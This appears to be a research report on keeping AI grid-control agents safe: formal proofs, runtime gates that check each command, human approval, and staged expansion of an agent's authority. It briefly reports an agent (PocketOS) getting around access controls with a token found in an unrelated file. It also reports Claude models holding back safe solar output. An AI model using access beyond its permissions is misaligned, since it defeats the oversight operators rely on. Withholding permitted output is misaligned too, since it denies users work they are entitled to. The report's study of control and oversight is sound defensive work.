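Suppose a proof limits the chance that an agent violates its specification to 1 in a million per decision, provided the model used in the proof is correct. If the model is wrong for 1 decision in 1,000, the overall limit is only about 1 in 1,000. Improving the proof to 1 in a billion would make almost no difference. If the specification omits a kind of harm, the limit doesn't cover that harm.

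The proposal's supporters accept much of this. Dalrymple says the guarantee holds only if the conditions of use are consistent with the model. Ammann writes that as proving becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

One reply is that this is progress, because people can read and argue about a specification but not about the numbers inside a neural network. Ammann's programme is developing tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. The work-permit example partly supports this reply, because the checking program exposed the missing rule about issuing permits but couldn't expose the false assumption about the crew.

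Supporters also say that the world model needn't be exact. It can allow a line's reactance to be anything within 10% of the recorded value, or give a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the proof then holds for every case in the range. But allowing for more cases makes the bound looser. If the model allowed any breaker record to be wrong, hardly any switching action would pass.

Another reply is to keep checking the model during operation. Dalrymple wants continuous monitoring to confirm that real conditions still match the model's assumptions, and Ammann describes pairing the main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. Monitoring should catch many wrong breaker records, because the metered flows will not match the predicted ones. It would not have caught the rule that Virginia's data centres used to count voltage dips, because that rule had no visible effect until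 the dips occurred.

Writing the specification may be harder than supporters expect. One of Ammann's example specifications limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. In the earlier storm example, a controller that needlessly cut off 100 MW of customers would meet that limit.

The replies seem much stronger for software than for grids, because a program's code is a nearly complete description of what the program will do, whereas a grid's behaviour also depends on trees, crews, neighbouring companies and customers' equipment.

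### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, to put the proposal into practice. It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, and ARIA (2024) gave balancing electricity grids as an example use.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

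The programme has also moved away from physical infrastructure. ARIA (2024) had planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase of applications and £8.4 million on a second. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped the second phase and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, while the first-phase projects run to completion. Dalrymple favoured software on the grounds that AI is changing society sooner than expected and that results come back faster in information technology. Some of this work could still protect grids. One idea was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power and water systems now use in place of dedicated wires. It would keep intruders out but would not stop an authorised agent from disconnecting the wrong power line.

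PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes the programme's main electricity project, at the University of Oxford. It concerns the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect over the next decade. No central computer could easily direct them all, so the researchers use reinforcement learning to train many agents to coordinate, much like the ten agents that shared spare capacity in an earlier example. The group says the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting this method.

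The project aims to build a set of test problems and a software platform, then extend the platform to work with ARIA's gatekeeper. It lists two main results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a learned controller that varies the power use of AI data centres to help keep the grid's frequency steady. The group does not claim a formal guarantee for either.

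ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration, and Ammann hopes to return to energy as the tools mature. But the programme is unlikely to deliver a formally verified controller to a working control room, because the second phase has been cancelled and only about a year is left.

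## Checking each action before it is carried out

Engineers who can't prove that an agent will always behave safely can still use a runtime gate to check each command before it reaches the equipment. The gate has to predict the result of only one action in one situation, which takes far less computing than proving that the agent is safe in every situation.

### From request to release

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate for language model agents that handles each request in six steps:

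1. The agent chooses a command from a fixed list: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a limited amount of demand, or do nothing. The gate rejects anything else, including numbers out of range and equipment that doesn't exist.
2. The gate takes a snapshot of the grid, with its switch positions, demand, generation and equipment limits.
3. It applies the command to the snapshot and solves a DC power flow.
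4. It tests the predicted state against the safety limits.
5. If the state passes every test, the gate releases the command.
6. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits that the command would have broken, and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

In symbols, the gate releases action a only if a is a valid command and

f(x, a) ∈ S

where x is the snapshot, f is the network model's prediction and S is the set of states within the safety limits. The agent has no password for the breakers, so it can't act except through the gate.

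A snapshot may be out of date by the time the command is sent, because a line may trip or another agent may act after the check. The gate's approval should therefore expire within seconds and cover only the exact command that was checked. In one of Xia's experiments, the gate issues a token that works only for the approved settings.

Few published grid agents have such a gate. Rojas and colleagues rate the checks in several of them as partial or implicit, and Rafy found no explicit gate in three of four earlier agents that can carry out grid actions.

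### Simplex and shielding

The idea is older than language models. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. The system runs the fast program but lets it only rearrange the items, then checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the job, so the system always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

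A physical controller's output is harder to judge as right or wrong, so Sha's simplex architecture checks whether a command would leave the system in a state that a simple, trusted controller could still handle. It rejects a command that might lead to instability and allows any other. Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a new, complex main flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can manage.

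Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learned controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the controller's choice if it is unsafe. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), controllers that trained with a shield outperformed those that received one only after training. The latter may have learned a strategy that the shield kept interrupting.

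All of these designs have to look ahead. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can save it. With a braking deceleration a and a distance d to the wall, the car can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

v ≤ √(2ad)

If a car is 100 metres from a wall and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the fastest it can go and still stop in time is 40 metres per second. A gate that tested only whether the car had touched the wall would allow any speed.

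Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, whose moves on a power grid may include lightning strikes. The controller must avoid every state from which the environment's next moves could force a violation.

### Why the gate must test N-1 security

In the three-line example at 300 MW, a gate that tests only present flows would let the agent open a line, but one that also tests N-1 security would block it. The agent can then ask for 140 MW more generation in the city. Once the meters show that the transfer has fallen to 160 MW, the same switching request passes.

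Neither Rafy's gate nor Malik's shield performs this test. *Digital Twin for Real-Time Security Assessment and Flexibility Activation* (2026) describes a network model of the Danish island of Bornholm that does the necessary calculation. The model runs an AC power flow for the loss of each line or transformer and applies the same limits as in normal operation. It uses the results to adjust generation in advance rather than to enforce strict N-1 security, because some outages on a local grid inevitably cut customers off.

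People have caused an accident almost identical to the three-line accident without any AI. The *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes how the German company E.ON Netz switched off a double 380 kV line on November 4, 2006, to let a cruise ship travel down the river Ems. A calculation nine minutes earlier had shown that every flow was within its limits. The staff wrongly judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would also survive a further outage.

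Half an hour later, another line was close to tripping. The staff connected two busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation, expecting this to lower the line's current by about 80 amperes. They didn't simulate that step either. The current rose by 67 amperes and the line tripped, starting a cascade that split the European grid into three parts and cut power to more than 15 million households.

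A gate with an N-1 test would have caught the first mistake, and simulating the repair would have caught the second, provided the gate had the right limits. E.ON Netz says its staff didn't know that the neighbouring company's end of the overloaded line would trip at 2,100 amperes. E.ON Netz's own end was set to trip at 3,000. The neighbour says it had sent E.ON Netz the lower figure in 2003.

### What the release guarantee covers

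Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the listed limits, on three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the network model exactly predicts every quantity the limits cover. The proof takes a few lines. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is within the limits, and if the model is exact, the predicted state is the real one.

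Engineers can make an agent's actions go through the gate by controlling who holds the passwords, although the PocketOS agent got around a similar arrangement by using a token it found in an unrelated file. Like the formal proofs, the gate's guarantee is only as good as the network model, and Rafy's DC model leaves out voltage.

Rafy tested the gate on a simulated grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). A random program stood in for the language model. Rafy set it to propose an unsafe action 84% of the time in 500 trials that represented an agent under attack, and 6% of the time in 500 ordinary trials. These rates therefore don't measure how real agents behave. The gate stopped all 461 unsafe proposals, while a check of the command's format stopped none. The gate refused no safe proposal in the ordinary trials.

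But Rafy had used the gate's own network model to label the proposals safe or unsafe. He acknowledges that the perfect score shows only that the software follows its own rule, not what happens when the model is wrong. He tested that in a second experiment by giving the gate incorrect demand measurements or branch ratings.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted, demand wrong | Unsafe actions accepted, ratings too high |
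|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Optimistic ratings did more damage than demand errors because they all erred in the dangerous direction, while the demand errors were random, up to the stated size, and partly cancelled out. The exact percentages depend on ratings that Rafy invented, mostly by adding 35% to each branch's normal flow.

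A safety margin is the obvious remedy. If the three lines' true ratings might be 20% below the recorded 160 MW each, the gate should use 128 MW. The three lines are then N-1 secure up to 256 MW instead of 320 MW, so on busy days the utility has to run more expensive generation in the city.

### Giving the gate its own evidence

Measurements and ratings may be off by a few percent, and records can also be wrong about how the grid is connected. Rafy didn't test this second kind of error, but Xia did in November 2026, on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The agent asks to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage, and the gate has to keep the voltage at every point below 105% of nominal.

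Local grids deliver power on three live wires, or phases, and a small solar unit usually connects to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the network model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. A gate that relied on the same data as the agent approved 3% of unsafe requests when the records were correct, 42% when they listed the wrong phase, and 24% when they understated the impedance of a line. This is the common-cause failure from the earlier layered example, in which the gate was supposed to miss 1 unsafe proposal in 100.

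Xia's improved gate adds two kinds of evidence. It reads up to four customers' electricity meters, chosen where the model predicts the largest rise, and approves only if

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit

at each of them. It then carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial step and compares the measured rise with the predicted one.

Suppose a meter reads 103.0% of nominal voltage and the model predicts a rise of 1.2 points. The predicted voltage of 104.2% passes the check. But if the true rise is 2.4 points, the voltage will reach 105.4%. A half-size trial step should raise the reading by 0.6 points but raises it by 1.2, so the gate stops the action. With a quarter-size step, the gap between the predicted and actual rise is only 0.3 points, which is easier to miss because each reading varies by about 0.1.

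| Gate | Unsafe approved, wrong phase label | Unsafe approved, wrong line impedance | Safe refused, correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own data | 42% | 24% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% margin | 13% | 0% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% margin | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With meter readings | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| With a trial step | 21% | 23% | 3% |
| With both | 12% | 10% | 22% |

Meter readings alone help less with phase-label errors because the meters' own labels come from the same faulty records. Independent evidence also helped when Xia deliberately falsified measurements.

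The comparison probably makes margins look worse than they would be in practice. Xia placed every safe request within 1% of the limit, where a margin is bound to refuse many of them. On a grid where requests seldom come that close, a 0.5% margin would refuse far fewer safe requests and might be the better protection against small accidental errors. The improved gate's refusals also cluster near the limit. Without the trial step, it refused 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those at least 0.75% away.

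By contrast, when a switch record was wrong, the ordinary gate's consistency tests detected the conflict with the measurements every time, so the gate approved no unsafe requests. But it also rejected every safe request, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the record.

A breaker can't be partly opened as a trial, so the nearest equivalent for line switching is to read the current through the breaker first. If the records show a loaded line but the meter reads zero, the gate should block the action until someone finds out why.

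### Instructions, optional checks and compulsory checks

Xia also replaced the agent with three Claude models and gave them access to the meters and the trial step. The table shows the number of voltage violations among 23 unsafe requests with a wrong phase label. For comparison, a simple script approved whatever the network model showed to be safe.

| Proposer | No gate | Safety rules in the instructions | Gate outside the agent | Safe output released without a gate |
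|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 68% |
| Script | 13 | not tested | 2 | 100% |

The models did much better than the script, mostly because they chose to read the meters and then trimmed or refused requests. In doing so, they also held back about a quarter to a third of the solar output that would have been safe to release, while the script behind a gate released 96% of it.

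Written rules made no clear difference. The three models caused seven violations with the rules and five without them. A second script that followed the same rules exactly still caused six violations in 23 requests, so the models' compliance was not the main problem. The script caused violations because rules simple enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. When calling it was optional, Haiku did so in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call compulsory didn't reduce violations. With wrong phase labels, Haiku had 9 violations in 50 unsafe cases when the call was optional and 11 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet had 10 and 13. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the violations were requests that the gate had wrongly approved.

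The models may have been less careful than before because they had a checker to rely on, but they also had fewer meter readings and no trial step of their own. When the gate used a quarter-size trial step, 44 of its 135 approvals were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 when it used a half-size step.

Making the check compulsory is still useful for an agent that would otherwise skip it. A script that never called the gate caused 18 violations in the 50 cases when the check was optional. When the check was compulsory, the script caused no violations, but it also released no power.

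### When a refusal does harm

A gate can also cause a blackout by blocking an action that would prevent one. In the earlier storm example, raising generation in the city by 20 MW relieves both overloaded lines, but the grid still wouldn't be N-1 secure, since one more outage would put 310 MW on the last line. A gate that requires every limit to be met would block the increase. Rafy's gate would reject even a command to do nothing, because it checks whether the present state is within limits. The tests of that gate with wrong inputs excluded cases in which the grid was already unsafe.

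When the grid is already outside its limits, the gate needs an exception like the one for the pace limits. It could allow any action that reduces at least one violation, makes none worse and breaks no new limit. The 20 MW increase would pass. Cutting off 100 MW of customers would also relieve the lines, but it would break the limit on disconnected demand, so the gate would block it unless an operator decided that no less disruptive action would work.

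Some refused actions would pass if they were smaller. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) describes a gate that reduces an infeasible request to the largest version that passes. If the three lines carry 300 MW and an agent requests 40 MW of additional battery charging in the city, the gate would allow 20 MW, which brings the transfer to the N-1 limit of 320 MW. The gate must also report the reduction to the agent, which may otherwise plan its next step as if it had received all 40 MW.

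For emergencies, Hobbs and colleagues favour a few simple fallback actions that engineers have verified in advance. Their main example is Auto GCAS, which stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground by always rolling the wings level and pulling up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. Grid operators could prepare a similar response for each important line and simulate it every few minutes, so that nobody has to improvise as the staff did in 2006.

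Auto GCAS also shows how much false alarms matter. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions last. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. They could do so at any time, which helped them trust it. Control room staff may be just as impatient with a gate that refuses 22% of safe requests near the limit.

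The gate should also limit how often an agent can try again. If the gate misses 1 unsafe proposal in 100 and an agent submits 50 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched systems, in which the fallback keeps control until a condition is met, such as a person assessing the problem. After several refusals in a row, the agent should lose its authority until an operator decides whether to restore it. If the gate fails, it should block all actions.

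### Actions too fast to check

Rafy's gate typically took 0.18 milliseconds on its 14-point grid. An N-1 test on a large grid takes much longer. If a grid has 10,000 components and each outage takes a tenth of a second to simulate, the test takes about 17 minutes on one computer or 10 seconds on 100.

That is fast enough for planned switching. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that operators in Germany take about 45 minutes to work out changes to the grid's connections, while those in Belgium aim for less than 30. Software that proposes such changes has to produce them within 15 minutes so that people have time for further studies. Running every kind of validation would still take too much computing, so the researchers' software checks only the settled state of the grid and leaves the other checks to the operators.

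Voltage control and battery responses may have to happen within seconds, but Xia's meter readings take minutes. Engineers can do the slow part of the check beforehand. For example, a computer could calculate every five minutes the range of battery output that stays safe under any single outage. The gate then only has to check that each command falls within that range, which takes microseconds. The range must be narrow enough to allow for changes before the next calculation, and the gate must stop using it as soon as a line trips. If an action is too fast even for this check, conventional protection should handle it instead of the agent.

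### Human approval

Many agent designs replace the gate with a human reviewer or add one after it. The difficulty is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen should therefore make refusing as easy as approving.

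Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a website that covered the test, people stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automated mode, and approving code differs from running a grid. Still, these people missed more than 8 in 10 dangerous commands, whereas the British regulator usually assumes that an operator misses 1 case in 10.

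Other evidence supports this, though less dramatically. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission requests, depending on how the system was set up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness.

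Trained staff may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The study measured only how often people followed bad advice, not how often they overlooked a danger that the AI had failed to mention. An operator would have to notice such a danger in the three-line accident.

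Reducing the number of requests is probably easier than changing how people review them. California's reviewers together have about 40 hours a day for more than 700 outage requests. If a gate could reliably settle 19 out of 20, they could spend more than an hour on each of the remaining 35. People also seem to review whole plans more critically than single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so an operator might do better to review a complete switching sequence than to approve each breaker separately.

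Another approach is to have the operator choose between several plans, which takes more thought than pressing "approve". *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a transmission control room, which offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the decision and the switching to people. A utility can measure how well any review arrangement works by adding known unsafe requests to the queue, with safeguards so that approving them cannot operate the equipment, and counting how many the operators catch.

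## Expanding an agent's authority in stages

A utility can measure how well its reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by planting unsafe requests in the review queue. It still has to decide when the agent may start sending requests to that queue and when, if ever, people can stop reviewing each one. A cautious utility gives the agent no power to act at first and adds permissions as evidence accumulates.

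| Stage | What the agent may do | Largest harm it can cause | Evidence the stage provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Read live data and make proposals that nobody carries out | None through its proposals | How often the proposals are unsafe |
| Advice | Show proposals to operators, who do the switching themselves | Whatever an operator does on bad advice | How operators respond to the proposals |
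| Action after approval | Send a command once an operator has approved it | The worst command an operator might approve | Whether commands work on the real equipment |
| Autonomous action within tight limits | Act alone at one substation, with a cap on each change | The worst combination of commands that the limits allow there | How the grid responds to a series of the agent's actions |
| Wider authority | Act alone at more substations, with higher caps | The worst that all those substations can do at the same moment | How the agent's actions in different places affect one another |

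The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology. They advise pushing data out of the operational network instead of giving an AI system lasting access to it. A one-way link like this suits shadow mode well, because an agent that can't send anything to the grid can't switch anything, even if someone sets its permissions wrongly.

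### Sixty days in shadow mode

Suppose the agent makes 50 proposals a day in shadow mode and may move on to advice after 3,000 proposals with none unsafe. That takes 60 days. By the earlier sample-size formula, 3,000 clean trials rule out a failure rate above

3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

with 95% confidence. If one proposal is unsafe, the bound rises to 4.74 / 3,000, or about 0.16%, and the agent stays in shadow mode. Engineers look for the cause, repair it and start counting again from zero.

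This can hold back a good agent, but the delay is only 60 days. Engineers can also study an unsafe proposal made in shadow mode without the harm it could cause if carried out.

Even a rate of 0.1% means one unsafe proposal every 20 days if the agent makes 50 proposals a day. That may be tolerable for advice, which operators and a runtime gate still check, but it would be far too often for an agent acting alone. If the gate misses 1 in 100 unsafe proposals, and its misses are independent of the agent's errors, an unsafe action gets through about every five and a half years.

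Graders have to judge all 3,000 proposals, but they can take their time because nobody is waiting to carry them out. Suppose a technician finds on Tuesday that a breaker recorded as closed has been open since Monday morning. The graders can rerun Monday's proposals with the breaker in its true position, and some that looked safe may turn out to be unsafe.

### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, the agent's decisions don't affect the grid. If it proposes at 9:00 to open a line and the operators leave the line closed, then at 9:05 it sees a grid with that line still in service. After 60 days, the engineers have 3,000 proposed first steps but no record of what the agent would do after any of them was carried out. In Malik's simulations, a controller that picked disconnections at random seems to have used up the grid's margin through a series of actions that each passed the check.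 Engineers running a shadow trial would have assessed those actions one at a time and might have found nothing wrong.

The equipment doesn't respond either, so a sticking breaker or a late confirmation goes unnoticed. Other controllers don't respond yet, but once an agent starts to relieve the line that used to limit them, battery owners may change their charging, and a neighbouring company may plan around the agent's usual behaviour.

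Shadow mode also leaves operators' responses untested, because they don't see the agent's proposals. Once they do, they may check less. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who depend on AI can miss safety information the AI has missed, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

The advice stage shows some of this, but counting only the proposals that operators accept can make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose 5 of the agent's 3,000 proposals are unsafe and operators reject 4 of those. The accepted proposals then contain one failure, although an agent acting alone would carry out all five. Graders should therefore keep judging every proposal as the agent first made it, including the ones operators reject.

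### From advice to one substation

The utility needs to write down the rules for expanding and reducing the agent's authority before the trial starts, when nobody has a stake in the result. These are examples for a grid with 20 substations.

| Stage | Moves up when | Goes back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 3,000 proposals in a row are safe | An unsafe proposal restarts the count |
| Advice | 3,000 more are safe, and operators catch an agreed share of planted unsafe ones | One unsafe proposal returns the agent to shadow mode |
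| Action after approval | 300 commands in a row have the effect that the network model predicted | A command has an effect that nobody can explain |
| Autonomous action at one substation | 60 days pass without a broken limit, including some of very high demand | The agent breaks a limit or leaves its operating domain, or the gate fails |
| Wider authority | Each increase follows another 60 days on the same terms | The same events, at every substation that might share the cause |

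People should decide each promotion to a higher level of authority, and they can take their time. When an agent breaks a limit, its return to a lower level has to be automatic and immediate, because it could otherwise keep its current authority for days until a committee meets.

Starting with one substation matters most when a fault would affect all of them. Suppose all 20 substations are in the city and each has a battery that can charge at up to 20 MW. The three lines carry 300 MW, 20 MW below the level at which they lose N-1 security. A software fault makes the agent charge every battery under its control as fast as its permissions allow, and also causes the gate to wrongly approve the charging.

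| Limit on each battery | Agent controls 1 substation | Agent controls all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 305 MW, still N-1 secure | 400 MW, N-1 security lost |
| 20 MW (no cap) | 320 MW, exactly at the N-1 limit | 700 MW, all three lines overloaded |

The fault would black out the city with 20 substations and no cap, but with one substation and a 5 MW cap, it is only something for the engineers to investigate. Like the earlier pace limits, the cap has to cover the battery's total change as well as each step. The cap works even if both the agent and the gate fail, provided that the battery's own controller enforces it.

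Because a breaker is either open or closed, an agent's authority over line switching can't be capped at 5 MW. The equivalent is to start at a substation that the grid could lose completely without exceeding its limits, so that even the worst series of commands there leads to a situation operators have already planned for.

Starting with one substation produces evidence slowly. If the 50 daily proposals come evenly from 20 substations, one substation supplies 2.5 a day, or 150 in 60 days. Even if all 150 are safe, they rule out only failure rates above 2%. Reaching 3,000 at that pace would take more than three years. The trial at one substation therefore can't replace the earlier count, but it does test whether live actions turn out as the shadow record suggested. Meanwhile, the agent continues making shadow proposals at the other 19.

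A trial at one substation also can't show how the agent's decisions in different places combine, as in the earlier example of ten agents that all claimed the same spare capacity. Expanding from 1 substation to 2, 5, 10 and then 20 is therefore better than jumping straight to 20. With 60 days at each step before the last, the whole plan takes about a year if nothing goes wrong.

### Deployments outside the grid

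Google moved a learned controller from giving advice to direct control in stages. From 2016, the controller recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators vetted each one and applied it by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the next step. Every five minutes, the controller reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and picks those that save the most energy within the safety constraints. It sends these actions to the data centre, where the local control system carries them out.

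Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' list of constraints, and the local control system then checks them against its own. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication, and monitoring checks for broken constraints. If one is broken, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth handover to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules can take over the cooling, and operators can override the AI at any time.

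Google also gave up some savings by keeping the controller within a narrower range than it could have used, and planned to widen the range later. The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. One operator was amazed to see the system use winter conditions to make colder water than normal. That result was welcome, but a controller that can find unexpected operating states can also find bad ones, which is one reason for the narrow range.

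Gamble and Gao's account covers safeguards much better than evidence. They don't report how often the system broke a constraint or handed over control, or what track record Google required before letting it act. They say Google made the change because applying the recommendations took operators too much effort, which explains the motive but doesn't show that the change was safe. Cooling also leaves more time to correct mistakes than a transmission grid does, because a room full of servers takes a while to overheat but a cascading grid failure can be over in seconds.

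A more recent example is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that several learned controllers from the automation company Yokogawa now directly run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas. According to OGN's *Aramco, Yokogawa commission AI agents at gas facility*, Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. OGN's *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant* adds that the controllers trained on a plant simulator and, for safety, work through the existing control system. It reports early reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and 5% in electricity use. These figures again measure savings, so they don't help estimate a failure rate.

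### How far grid operators have gone

The best-documented staged rollout of agents on a power grid is the California system operator's, for managing outages. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how the supplier, OATI, interviewed more than 200 staff and then built artificial test cases. By July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time. The plan was to test them in parallel next, then add them step by step to the software that handles outage requests, with December as the goal. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan made wider use depend on performance targets, testing, review and executive approval.

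That is a sensible order, and it brought the agents into daily use as advisers. But the pilot first set out to measure whether operators spent less time on each outage, and the operator was still working out a baseline for that. An agent can save a lot of time by overlooking difficult cases, so time saved doesn't show whether it catches them. At a 2026 conference panel that Khuhro summarises, someone asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel gave no miss rate, but recommended comparing the model's output with classical methods and validating it separately for each use and each balancing area (a region whose operator keeps supply and demand equal).

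Other operators also limit software to giving advice or have not yet gone that far. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the GridOptions decision aid covered only eight Dutch substations in early 2025 and was too slow for anything but day-ahead planning. Those limits came from computing time, but they have much the same effect as a cautious first stage. The two European operators described in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* still choose their switching plans by hand, using experience and expert judgement. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," says PJM's chief strategy officer in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

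CISA and ASD's ACSC would probably approve of that caution. They advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and they say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. More plans may emerge in New York. Utility Dive reports that the regulator's September 2026 order also requires utilities to disclose their AI policies and procedures so that the commission can judge whether they are adequate.

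### An update that skipped the stages

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike showed what can happen when an organisation stages only some of its changes. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everybody else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out frequent small files that specified what the program should look for. It regarded these as configuration data, so it did not release them in stages.

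At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released one of these files to its customers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the file, which could use 21 pieces of information, and the program, which supplied only 20. Every earlier test and file had used a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", for the twenty-first, so the program had never read it. One of the new entries required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 pieces of information.

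More than 8 million computers went into a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company had relied on a stress test from March, on the checker and on the success of four earlier files. Those files had worked, but none had run under the condition that caused the failure.

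CrowdStrike concluded in its own analysis that each such file should go out in stages. It now sends a file to a small group of machines first and watches the results before moving to a larger group. If the first group had held 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed. Staging works very well against this kind of fault because a crashed computer is hard to miss. No alarm sounds when a grid loses N-1 security, so somebody also has to run the N-1 calculation after every action.

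The faulty file contained no AI, but an agent also has parts that seem too minor to roll out in stages, such as a sentence in its instructions or a tool description. Changing either can alter what the agent does at all 20 substations at once.

### When earlier evidence stops counting

The 3,000 clean proposals came from one agent using one set of tools on one grid. If the agent, tools or grid changes, engineers have to ask which of those proposals the agent might now make differently and which might now have a different effect.

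| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | Every count of the agent's proposals | The full test set, then shadow mode from zero |
| New or altered tool | Results for any task that can use the tool | Tests of each command on a hardware rig, then shadow mode and approved actions for those tasks |
| New line or different substation layout | Predicted flows and N-1 results | A comparison of the network model with the meters, then shadow mode for the affected area |
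| New relay setting or line rating | Past judgements of what was safe | Grading of old proposals under the new limits, and a test of the gate |

The old version can stay in service while a new one is in shadow mode, provided the old one is still safe to use. Waiting another 60 days may be unnecessary. Because a shadow agent doesn't affect the grid, feeding last season's recorded inputs to the new version gives nearly the same evidence as running it in shadow mode at the time would have. Replaying 3,000 decisions at a minute each takes about two days.

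This works only if nobody used those records to develop the new version, and if they include all the data it might request, such as readings from a meter that the old version ignored. The method won't work with poor logs, and Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are already holding back wider use of AI at utilities. Like shadow mode, a replay tests only single steps, so the new version should still go through the approval stage and the single substation before it gets all 20.

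The supplier of a language model may also withdraw it before the year-long plan ends. Khuhro mentions running open-weight models on a utility's own computers as a way to protect sensitive data. Doing so would also let the utility decide when to change versions. For purchased equipment, which sometimes has AI built in, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that require the supplier to give details of the AI features and let the operator switch them off.

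### Detecting drift

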